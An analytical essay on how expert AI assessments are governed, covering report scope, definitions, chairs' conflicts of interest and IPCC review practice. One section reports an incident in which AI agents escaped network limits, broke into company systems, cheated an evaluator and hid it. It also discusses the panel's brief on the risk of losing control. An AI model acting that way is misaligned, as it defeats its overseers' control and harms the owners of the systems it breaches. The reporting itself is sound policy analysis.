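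### Risks, benefits and "emerging risks"

Authors can also influence policy when they decide what to cover. The International AI Safety Report is about risks. Bengio and colleagues explain that the governments at Bletchley asked for it so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". They acknowledge that AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, but they do not try to measure those benefits.

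A risk report can legitimately leave the benefits of AI to other reports, just as a flood survey leaves out the benefits of living by the sea. But a town deciding whether to build a sea wall also needs to know what the wall will cost. Likewise, a minister who reads only about the dangers of AI cannot work out how much would be lost by restricting it.

The UN panel has to cover opportunities as well as risks, and one experiment it describes shows why this is useful. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics, some of them with AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and those with a version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the version with hints reduced this harm. An author interested only in benefits or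 only in risks might have left out some of these results.

Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for confining the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI: careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and other bodies, including the UN panel, were going to assess AI's broader effects. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration could have supported a narrow or a broad scope, since governments singled out frontier risks in it but also mentioned fairness, accountability and privacy.

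The definition does not fully explain which topics the safety report covers. The report kept scams and fake intimate images, which are already well documented, as well as job losses and people's growing dependence on AI companions. It dropped bias, though the most advanced models can be biased too. The better justification for dropping bias is that another body would cover it, but the UN panel published nothing until five months after the safety report. The panel's report discussed bias, privacy and environmental damage but mentioned copyright only in passing.

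A minister who sees only the 2026 edition might conclude that experts have stopped worrying about the subjects it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues list these subjects in a footnote near the front. The list belongs in the executive summary, which more people will read.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the reason given for writing about dangers that researchers do not yet understand well. In the safety report, the dilemma is that acting too early and waiting too long are both dangerous. The executive summary of the UN panel's report uses the same term to urge haste. It mentions only the danger of waiting, warning that "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". A later chapter restores some of the balance by noting that early decisions have "insufficient scientific grounding".

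How strong the dilemma is depends on whether the harm is likely to arrive before the evidence does. Take the town with the sea wall again, where a needless wall costs 1, a missing one costs 9 and the chance of a damaging rise in the sea is 20%. If the town builds now, its expected loss is 0.8. Suppose it could instead wait for a study that will settle the matter. It would then lose only if the sea is going to rise and does so before the town can finish the study and build. Call the chance that a damaging rise comes too soon *q*. The expected loss from waiting is

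9 × 0.2 × *q* = 1.8*q*,

which is less than 0.8 when *q* is below about 44%. The town should wait if the study will probably be in time and build now if it probably won't.

The executive summaries of the two AI reports give no estimate of *q*, which must vary a great deal between risks. Job losses would probably show up in employment statistics while governments still had time to respond. If someone designed a pathogen with AI's help, the first conclusive evidence might be the outbreak. Presenting a single dilemma for all of AI hides this difference, so authors should say what evidence they expect for each risk and when.

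The frame also suggests that governments must either act or wait, which obscures measures that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents or give independent testers access to their models. These measures impose some burden, but much less than a mistaken ban would, and they make it more likely that evidence will arrive in time. Both reports discuss such measures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes incident databases and tracking how systems behave after release, and concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". The executive summary of its report would be more useful with that conclusion next to the warning.

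### The definition of AI

The UN panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition leaves out the people who build the systems.

Salvaggio traces how people disappeared from official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 it removed "human-defined" and the reference to design. The European Union put "designed" back in its 2024 AI Act but did not say who defines the objectives. The UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that the panel was apparently trying to be neutral but ended up taking a political position, because a definition that begins with what machines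 can do draws attention away from the companies that decide what they do.

The panel chose its wording because it considered AI "a moving target". The technology has changed several times, and the panel's members thought current systems were united more by learning from data than by any particular design. That explains why they avoided technical detail, but not why they left out developers, who will be involved whatever the design.

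"Erases" is too strong for the report as a whole. The panel notes that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and make many decisions about training data and safeguards internally. In a passage Salvaggio quotes, it blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". But legislators copy definitions without the surrounding chapters, as the European Union did with much of the OECD's definition. The 2026 safety report handles this better because Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, then explain in the next sentence how developers make it.

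### The September 2026 brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around the limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing each step. The UN panel published a brief about the incident on 21 September.

An annual report could not have responded so quickly. The 2026 safety report, which used evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of permanently escaping human control. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that at the India summit in February, Bengio named the rise of autonomous agents with access to the internet and login details as a key emerging risk. The incident began about three months later. Without the brief, governments would have waited until May 2027 for the panel's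 assessment of it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the AI testing organisation METR, and earlier research. It was cautious about what the incident meant. On the brief's web page, the panel says it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when one might happen. "Rather than issuing recommendations", it reviewed how people manage risk in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. In the brief, the panel also acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible while others consider it highly unlikely.

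The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), is less restrained. It states that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". "Unravelling" implies a general and continuing failure, which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with supporting research. The release also identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and a failure to use safeguards is poor evidence that they no longer work. The panel had a second and more serious concern, that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. It could have expressed this accurately by writing, "This incident raises doubts about whether current safeguards will work on more capable agents".

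Journalists picked up the stronger wording. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) took its headline straight from the release. The UN's own news service went further in a story republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling and that the panel had called for changes to safeguards. The brief contained no recommendations, yet on the day it came out it was reported as a call for action. The release had encouraged this by quoting a panel member, Qinghua Lu, who said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

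Much the same had happened in July, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a press release for its preliminary report. It quoted the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, who said the risks were "too high", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who urged leaders to act "without delay". Guterres is free to say so as a politician, but Ressa was judging how much risk the world should accept, which the panel is supposed to leave to governments. UN News then published an explainer by Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, under the headline "Why the world needs to act now". The panel should apply its rule to press releases too, and its members should approve them, because far more people will see the release than the report.

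Some critics thought the brief itself was slanted. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated it as a problem with AI agents. In their view, a company had failed to secure and supervise its own tests, and the panel presented this as a technical mystery that called for technical solutions. They want more attention to liability, which would make companies pay for the damage they cause.

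Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. They found that the panel then described agents as having "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Their complaint is fair, because "willingly" describes a motive, and the panel could have reported only what the agents did and wrote.

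Their other arguments are less convincing. They say the system "did exactly what it was built to do", but the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted that. An investigator can ask both why the agents behaved as they did and who should have stopped them. The panel did discuss liability. It said that liability gives companies an incentive to prevent harm, but that courts would struggle to decide what caused an accident and what counts as reasonable care. It also said that technical controls were not known to work perfectly. The panel would have broken its rule if it had recommended liability.

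### Too weak or already advocacy

Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second safety report, that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". A minister might reasonably ask how to respond. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up, and that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Officials there may have nobody to turn a summary of the evidence into a list of options, so a report that presents only the evidence may be too weak for them to use.

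Salvaggio and other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the experts are already engaged in politics. Both views are partly right, because they apply to different parts of the reports. The authors tend to advocate in general terms, as in "demands action", and to hold back when a minister most needs detail. They could cut the exhortations and say much more about what particular policies would achieve without breaking the rule against prescription.

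One example is the rules that apply only to models above a certain size. An order by President Biden, since revoked, required American developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers disagree about such thresholds. Some think they are useful if governments design them well, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with other measures.

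An assessment could help here without taking sides by making a conditional statement that a legislator could use immediately. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in AI increasingly came from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when people use them. So if a government relies only on a threshold for initial training, it will miss some of the models it wants to cover.

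### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also helped write the 2026 safety report, thinks a better summary of the evidence will not be enough. The paper, written before the UN panel existed, divides the work into producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Thousands of researchers produce evidence, and Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best available example of summarising it. Bommasani thought there was no suitable venue for forming a consensus, and that NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research, should provide one.

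The case for NeurIPS rests on its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers in 2025. The AI summits are a poor alternative because they change with the politics of the governments involved. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the summit about threats to all of humanity. Her successor, J.D. Vance, said at the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

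Bommasani proposes starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets throughout the year, invite papers that examine why studies conflict, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. Suitable subjects would include which tests of AI models to trust and how to set thresholds. NeurIPS would leave the question of whether governments should regulate AI at all to others.

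Bommasani expects some researchers to object that NeurIPS should stay out of policy. He replies that the conference already shapes scientific opinion when its reviewers choose papers, and that it already accepts work on AI policy. Others will say that the field is too divided, because some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure progress towards it.

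A harder problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, and many attendees work for them. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest among reviewers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, whereas a threshold for regulation could affect the employers of a large share of attendees. Machine-learning researchers also know less than lawyers or economists about what a rule would cost. And as Bommasani concedes, the IPCC's search for consensus may have led authors to play down extreme possibilities, the subject on which AI experts disagree most.

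The surveys are the most promising part of the plan. If NeurIPS asked the same questions every year and published the answers separately for academics and company employees, both AI reports could state how many researchers trust a particular test and whether those with a financial interest answer differently. They could do this even if the conference never agreed on anything.

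## Choosing the chair and authors: conflicts of interest and public advocacy

A conflict of interest is a tie, such as funding or employment, that could sway an expert's judgement or reasonably appear to. The IPCC had no formal policy on such ties for its first 23 years. Its member governments adopted one in 2011, after a dispute over the outside work of the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri.

### The accusations against Pachauri

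Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, became chairman in 2002. The IPCC did not pay him. He earned his living as head of The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a non-profit research organisation in Delhi, and also advised companies and banks. In December 2009, weeks after the CRU emails came out, Christopher Booker and Richard North wrote in the *Sunday Telegraph* that he was "making a fortune from his links with 'carbon trading' companies". They thought the payments "must run into millions of dollars", according to Hot Topic's *Report clears IPCC head Pachauri UK paper apologises*.

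The newspaper also complained that he had no qualifications in climate science (NDTV, 2010). That was a poor objection, because one of the IPCC's three working groups deals with ways of limiting emissions, a subject for energy economists, and the chairman does not write the chapters.

TERI hired the accountants KPMG to examine Pachauri's finances and its own records. Toyota, Credit Suisse and other companies had paid for his advice, but the money had gone to TERI, according to a *Financial Times* story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments* (2010). KPMG found no evidence that he had gained personally from his advisory roles in a way that would have created a conflict of interest. Monbiot (2010), in *The Smearing of an Innocent man*, added that Pachauri earned between a tenth and a fifth as much as the heads of UN agencies, and that nobody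 at the *Telegraph* had contacted him to check the claims. The newspaper took down its article and apologised in August 2010.

KPMG's review refuted the newspaper's accusation, but TERI had commissioned the review, much as UEA had commissioned inquiries into itself, and its conclusion was only about personal gain. Pachauri ran TERI, which took fees from companies affected by climate policy. A director has a reason to keep such clients happy even if he receives none of the money himself. Nobody showed that this influenced an IPCC report, and such influence would have been hard to arrange with hundreds of authors. The IPCC could have avoided much of the trouble by asking Pachauri to declare TERI's clients as well as his own income when he became chair.

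Critics had a better case against his policy statements. In 2008 he advised people to give up meat one day a week. In August 2009 the news agency AFP asked him about a campaign to cut atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million, well below its level at the time. He said that as IPCC chairman he could not take a position, but that "as a human being I am fully supportive of that goal". The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, warned that advocacy by the IPCC's leaders could only hurt its credibility.

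Pachauri stayed on as chair until February 2015. Carbon Brief's *Pachauri steps down as head of UN climate panel* reported that he resigned after allegations of sexual harassment at TERI, which he denied. The allegations were unrelated to either dispute.

### What the IPCC's policy requires

The IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* now requires everyone with responsibility for a report to declare their interests: the chair and vice-chairs, the rest of the Bureau, the authors responsible for the content, the review editors, and the staff of the units that support each working group. The government delegates who approve the summary are exempt, although their governments have some of the largest stakes in it. Delegates openly represent those governments, so a declaration would add little.

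A potential conflict of interest exists when the circumstances could lead "a reasonable person" to question someone's objectivity or whether somebody has gained an unfair advantage. Jobs, consultancies, investments, patents and research money from companies can all count, as can a seat on the board of a campaign group if it is significant and relevant. Pachauri would almost certainly have had to declare the fees that companies paid to TERI.

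A committee of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts appointed by its parent UN agencies decides whether the IPCC's leaders have conflicts of interest. The working groups' bureaus consider conflicts among authors. Someone with a conflict should not be appointed unless they remove it, for example by giving up a consultancy. The policy makes an exception for people who can contribute something unique, provided that the IPCC can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly.

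The weakness is that the leaders mostly judge one another. Members cannot vote on their own cases, but they still rule on close colleagues. The disclosure forms are confidential, so readers have to trust the result.

The policy classes strong opinions as bias rather than conflicts of interest, so someone who believes a view is correct and has nothing to gain from it personally has no conflict. The IPCC is supposed to deal with bias by choosing author teams whose members hold different views. This is sensible, because a rule against opinions would exclude nearly everyone who understood the subject. But it doesn't address bias in the chair, which is a position held by one person.

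A dispute in 2011 showed why interests and opinions need different treatment. In May the IPCC announced that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. Of 164 scenarios, more than half put the share above 27%, but the 80% figure came from one of the most optimistic. McIntyre, the Climate Audit blogger, pointed out that Greenpeace and a renewable energy trade body had produced the scenario, and that its lead author, Sven Teske of Greenpeace, was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it.

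Teske's enthusiasm for wind and solar power was no reason to exclude him, any more than a coal company's engineer should be excluded for doubting them. But he was helping to judge his own work, which his employer was using in a campaign. His colleagues could have kept him on the chapter and asked someone else to assess that scenario. The IPCC's press office should have given the range.

### Yoshua Bengio's roles and opinions

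Pachauri came from outside climate science, whereas Bengio is one of the most eminent researchers in the field he assesses. When Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords about the second International AI Safety Report on the day it appeared, he described its chair as one of the "so-called godfathers of AI", according to Hansard (2026). Such a reputation makes ministers pay attention. It also brings invitations, and Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, sets out how many Bengio has accepted. The most relevant are these:

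| Role | Dates | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, International AI Safety Report | From November 2023; last documented term ended 31 March 2026 | Final say on scope, writers and wording |
| Co-chair, UN AI Panel | From 3 March 2026 | Leads 40 members, with Maria Ressa |
| Founder and co-president, LawZero | From 2025 | Helps run a non-profit that is developing a safer kind of AI |
| Adviser, Alignment Project | From July 2025 | Advises a British research fund on its direction |
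| Founder, Mila | Now its scientific adviser | Mila supplies half of the safety report's secretariat |

He also sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute.

He has made his views on AI policy public. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, months before the British government chose him as chair. In August 2024, while the first full report was in preparation, he signed a letter supporting a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from the developers of the largest models. In October 2025, a few months before the second edition, he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

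On 8 October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. His last documented term at the safety report had ended by then, but he was still co-chairing the UN panel. The panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident 17 days earlier.

Under the IPCC's definition, these opinions are bias and not conflicts of interest. LawZero is different because it has staff to pay. It is developing Scientist AI, which the AI Security Institute describes as safe by design. In the press release for the September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted Bengio, as co-chair, saying that the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". If governments conclude that the usual training methods are unsafe, they have more reason to fund alternatives such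 as LawZero's.

A reasonable person could ask about that, so Bengio would have to declare it under the IPCC's test. That does not mean LawZero's interests influenced either body's reports, and there is no published evidence that they did. Bengio had been warning about AI for two years before he founded LawZero, and he most likely founded it because he was worried. A modest remedy would be to give someone else the final say on any passage about Scientist AI or its direct competitors.

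### What the British government has answered

Members of the House of Lords have asked ministers about two of Bengio's ties, and Kahl describes the replies. One tie was a £720,000 contract that the government said in April 2025 it would award to Mila without competition. The first reason it gave for this was Mila's "unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair". The arrangement had the practical purpose of letting Mila hire the staff who would work on the report under Bengio's direction.

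British law requires officials to assess conflicts of interest before they award such a contract. They did so, but when a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, the minister replied that the law only requires it to confirm that the assessment exists. The public therefore doesn't know which conflicts officials considered.

The other reply was to an October 2026 question about the Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute leads. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and one of its first 60 grants went to LawZero. The peer asked how much LawZero had received, what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, what interests the board's members had declared, and which decisions they had stayed out of.

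The government answered that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. The government also said that the fund's advisers play no part in choosing which projects get money, which is the most important point in Bengio's favour. The AI Security Institute says that more than 800 applications came in, that it shortlisted 101, and that expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals.

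The answer did not address declarations or members standing aside. This is not evidence that Bengio failed to declare anything, and the government had announced the LawZero project and named him as its founder. But advisers who never see an application can still affect who wins by helping to write the criteria. The fund invited its first applications on the day it announced the board, so the advisers could have shaped that round only if officials had consulted them beforehand, and Kahl could not establish whether they had.

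The same question applies to other advisers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the board also included Zico Kolter, a director of OpenAI, which is one of the fund's backers. A short public register of the advisers' interests would settle the question for all of them.

Kahl argues more broadly that officials check the contract they award and reviewers check the grant application they judge, but nobody checks how these decisions fit together. But in this case one institution, the AI Security Institute, both helped run the report that Bengio chaired and managed the fund that supported his non-profit. The report also covers the sort of research that the institute does, so readers might wonder how freely Bengio could criticise the institute, or how freely its civil servants could disagree with him. The institute could have noticed this overlap between its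 own roles without auditing Bengio's work for Canada or the UN.

### The UN panel's declarations

The UN General Assembly requires panel members to declare financial, professional and personal interests. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Kahl reports that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal from particular decisions. He considers this a good example of how to handle conflicts of interest.

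Outsiders cannot tell how well it works, because the declarations are not public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the July report named the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They want the panel to publish each member's declaration, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.

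Their own article shows that disclosure takes little effort. It ends with a note that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the editors add that their website has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can quickly take both facts into account.

Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that governments argued fiercely over how much to limit their own involvement in the panel's work, but widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. They then passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its own rules. At the IPCC, member governments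 decide the policy on conflicts of interest.

One member in ten is not an alarming share, especially as companies build nearly all the leading models. What those four people work on matters more. An engineer from a company that sells AI agents could usefully explain how agents fail, but should not have the last word on whether that company's safeguards are adequate. Readers cannot check whether the panel observes this distinction. The same distinction applies to Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. News organisations have a commercial interest in how AI developers use their articles, so she might reasonably leave a passage on that subject to others.

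The accusations became more serious on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI came out. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline presents the UN's reply as an acknowledgement of "conflicts", but acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that it affected a finding. The resolution requires members to declare their interests because some will have conflicts. The seriousness of such a tie depends on how much the donor gave, on what terms, and whether it still has a stake in the company. If the panel had published those details in July, readers could have judged the story for themselves.

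### When recusal is not enough

A British case from the same month shows the limits of recusal. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They agreed he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not pass on what he learned at ARIA, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026).

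The arrangement lasted four days after Clifford's appointment at Anthropic became public. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), calling the conflict clear and asking whether any conflict would be too great to manage by recusal. Clifford resigned two days later, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until November under stricter terms, which ruled out any partnership between ARIA and Anthropic before then.

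The answer to the committee's question should depend on how much of the job the conflict affects. The chair of a funding agency can sit out one grant decision in fifty, but not every discussion of AI if the agency funds a great deal of it. By that standard, a senior employee of a leading AI company could serve on an AI assessment but not chair it. Bengio's position at LawZero is easier to manage, because few passages in either body's reports are likely to affect LawZero directly.

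### Three rules for a chair who has opinions

Recusal cannot deal with opinions, because a chair has views on nearly every subject in the report and would have to stand aside from most of the work. There are three main ways to handle a chair's public statements.

The strictest option is to require silence on policy. Judges accept a similar rule, and officials at the US Federal Reserve stop talking about interest rates in the days before they set them. A silent chair gives opponents less to quote. But the chair would still hold the same opinions, and the rule comes too late for someone who has already signed open letters. It would also put off some good candidates, because an expert who thinks AI might kill a great many people will not readily promise to keep quiet about how to prevent it. Silence only from the first draft until publication would be easier to accept, but the International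 AI Safety Report came out so often in 2025 and early 2026 that its chair would hardly ever have been free to speak.

Under a looser rule, chairs may say what they like as long as they speak only as individuals. The IPCC comes close to this. Under its communications strategy, people who speak for it should keep to the reports, avoid anything that sounds like advocacy, and make it clear when they are speaking for themselves. Pachauri was careful to do the last of these when he endorsed the target of 350 parts per million, but it helped him little, since AFP had asked him only because he chaired the IPCC. UN panel members serve in a personal capacity, but that only means they don't represent their governments. A newspaper still can't tell from it whether a co-chair's appeal to OpenAI's staff comes from the panel.

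The most permissive rule allows open advocacy with disclosure. It lets readers judge for themselves and removes the suspicion of a hidden agenda. Experiments suggest that moderate advocacy damages scientists' credibility less than many of them fear. But readers who know a chair's views still do not know how much those views have influenced the text. Disclosure can even backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain and two colleagues asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely but earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

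Salvaggio thinks such an effect is already visible, and blames Bengio's concern with existential risk for the UN panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who build it. This is weak evidence, because forty people produced the report and Bengio signed its introduction with Ressa, who is known for exposing the conduct of technology companies. Tucker and colleagues make the more careful complaint that the report's emphasis on frontier AI matches the research interests of some prominent members, and that nobody can tell whether this is a coincidence because the panel did not explain how it chose its topics.

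How freely a chair can advocate should depend on how much power the chair has. An IPCC chair shares authority with a large Bureau and hundreds of authors, and cannot rewrite a chapter. The UN panel has two co-chairs with different backgrounds. Open advocacy does limited harm in such bodies if the chair says each time that the view is personal and the panel keeps personal appeals out of its press releases. A chair with as much control as Bengio had over the International AI Safety Report should stay out of disputes over the policies the report discusses. If the organisers want a chair who campaigns, they should give the final say on disputed passages to a small group that includes at least one person who disagrees with the chair.

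### Who pays for AI expertise

AI has too few experts without any industry ties to choose only from among them, though that would be simplest. Companies employ many of the best researchers and pay for much of the work done in universities. Oweke worries that this favours commercial research over the study of AI's effects on society, and mentions accusations that some companies have suppressed unwelcome findings by their own staff.

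Much of the remaining money for research on AI risks comes from people who are already worried about them. The Alignment Project combines this kind of funding with support from companies. The UK AI Security Institute lists the project's backers, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as well as philanthropic funds devoted to AI safety. LawZero's grant therefore comes from a programme supported by some of the companies Bengio criticises, though part of their contribution is computing power rather than cash.

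Some of these ties are stronger than others. An employee with shares in an AI company could lose a fortune if governments restricted its products. A researcher with a grant from a safety foundation could lose the next grant by concluding that the danger is exaggerated, but could probably find other work. Both should declare their ties, and a committee should examine the employee's shares more closely than the researcher's grant.

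Before governments settled the UN panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. Companies would otherwise contribute through a separate advisory council, with a second council for civil society. Writers could then ask a company how its systems work without letting it draft the report's account of them. The IPCC has been less strict. Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist at ExxonMobil, has been an author of several of its reports.

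The Oxford cap is a good idea, but it covers only company money. A working group of ten with three members from companies and seven whose salaries came from safety foundations would meet the limit and still be lopsided. The organisers should count both kinds of funding and reserve some places for people who depend on neither, such as economists, lawyers and specialists in the safety of aircraft or medicines. They know less about how AI models work, but they can tell when a colleague is more confident than the evidence justifies.

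## Reviewing drafts, stating confidence and correcting errors

Even a well-chosen team of authors makes mistakes, and the IPCC relies on outside reviewers to catch them. Before the 2007 assessment went to print, reviewers questioned its most notorious passage, which claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The authors published the passage anyway, and the IPCC took almost three years to withdraw it.

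### How the IPCC reviews a draft

An IPCC chapter begins as a rough draft that only the report's authors see. They then write a first full draft for outside experts, who normally get eight weeks to comment. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft and a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. The authors revise both texts before governments meet to approve the summary. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), the drafts stay confidential until the report is finished. The IPCC then publishes them with every comment and the authors' replies.

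In *Peer Review*, Edwards describes the process as one of the 234 people who wrote the 2021 report on the physical science. Almost anyone who claims relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. Some of the most active had published nothing but blog posts, though they occasionally caught significant errors. Unlike a journal's referees, who can recommend rejecting a paper, reviewers cannot reject a chapter. But the authors must answer every comment and explain why they turned any down.

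The main difficulty in reviewing IPCC drafts is the volume of comments. The 2007 assessment drew about 90,000 and the sixth assessment 199,630, of which Working Group I received about 78,000, or some 330 for each author. IPCC staff need around four months to send out a draft and collect the comments. The authors keep rewriting in the meantime, so they end up answering criticism of sentences they have already changed.

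Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal properly with the comments. The IPCC created the role in 1999, after critics accused it of improperly altering a chapter of its second assessment. The accusation was false, but the rules had been vague about how a review should end. Review editors advise the authors and report in writing to the governments, but the authors have the final say. One of the three review editors on Edwards's chapter was exceptionally diligent, and the other two were less so. The leaders of each working group choose the review editors for their own report, so the check is not fully independent.

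Reviewers have the least success when they object to how authors frame a subject. Many reviewers of the 2018 report on 1.5°C were uneasy that it presented BECCS, the largely untested method of burning crops and burying the carbon dioxide, as workable on a huge scale. Some authors deflected these comments by replying that the IPCC must not be policy-prescriptive. Edwards admits to sometimes giving the same reply to comments on the 2021 report. It is a poor answer, because a reviewer who doubts that a technology will work is not asking anyone to recommend a policy.

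### Sources that no journal has reviewed

Much of what IPCC authors cite has already passed peer review, but the share varies widely between working groups. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) cites a count of the 14,000 references in the 2001 assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references, 59% of Working Group II's and 36% of Working Group III's. The rest included reports by governments, companies and the World Bank. A ban on such "grey literature" would leave authors with little to say about how farmers are adapting or what a power station costs.

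The IPCC allows authors to use grey literature if they check its quality first. They must give IPCC staff a copy of anything not publicly available, so that reviewers can ask for it. Since 2011 the rules have excluded blogs, social media and broadcasts, and they treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information.

### The glacier claim

The 2007 chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking faster than any others and that, at the present rate, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". It cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning* (Leake and Hastings, 2010) reported that the date came from a news story in *New Scientist*. The magazine had interviewed an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain, who later called the date speculation.

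According to the next sentence, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. This claim seems to come from a 1996 estimate for the year 2350, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. The glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that, to vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to melt about 25 times faster after 1999 than in the previous four decades.

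Because the IPCC had published the comments, the InterAcademy Council could trace how the passage survived. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and none criticised it. The second draft of the chapter drew 526 expert comments, 12 of them on this section. David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors noted, "Missed to clarify this one", and left the contradiction in. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University wrote that large glaciers in the Karakoram, at the western end of the region, appeared to be growing, and named papers to consult. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers.

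An IPCC staff member complained that the section had only one reference, and the authors replied that they had added more. India's government, commenting on the draft summary, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors shortened the summary, and the claim did not appear in the final version, but nobody seems to have taken India's objection back to the chapter.

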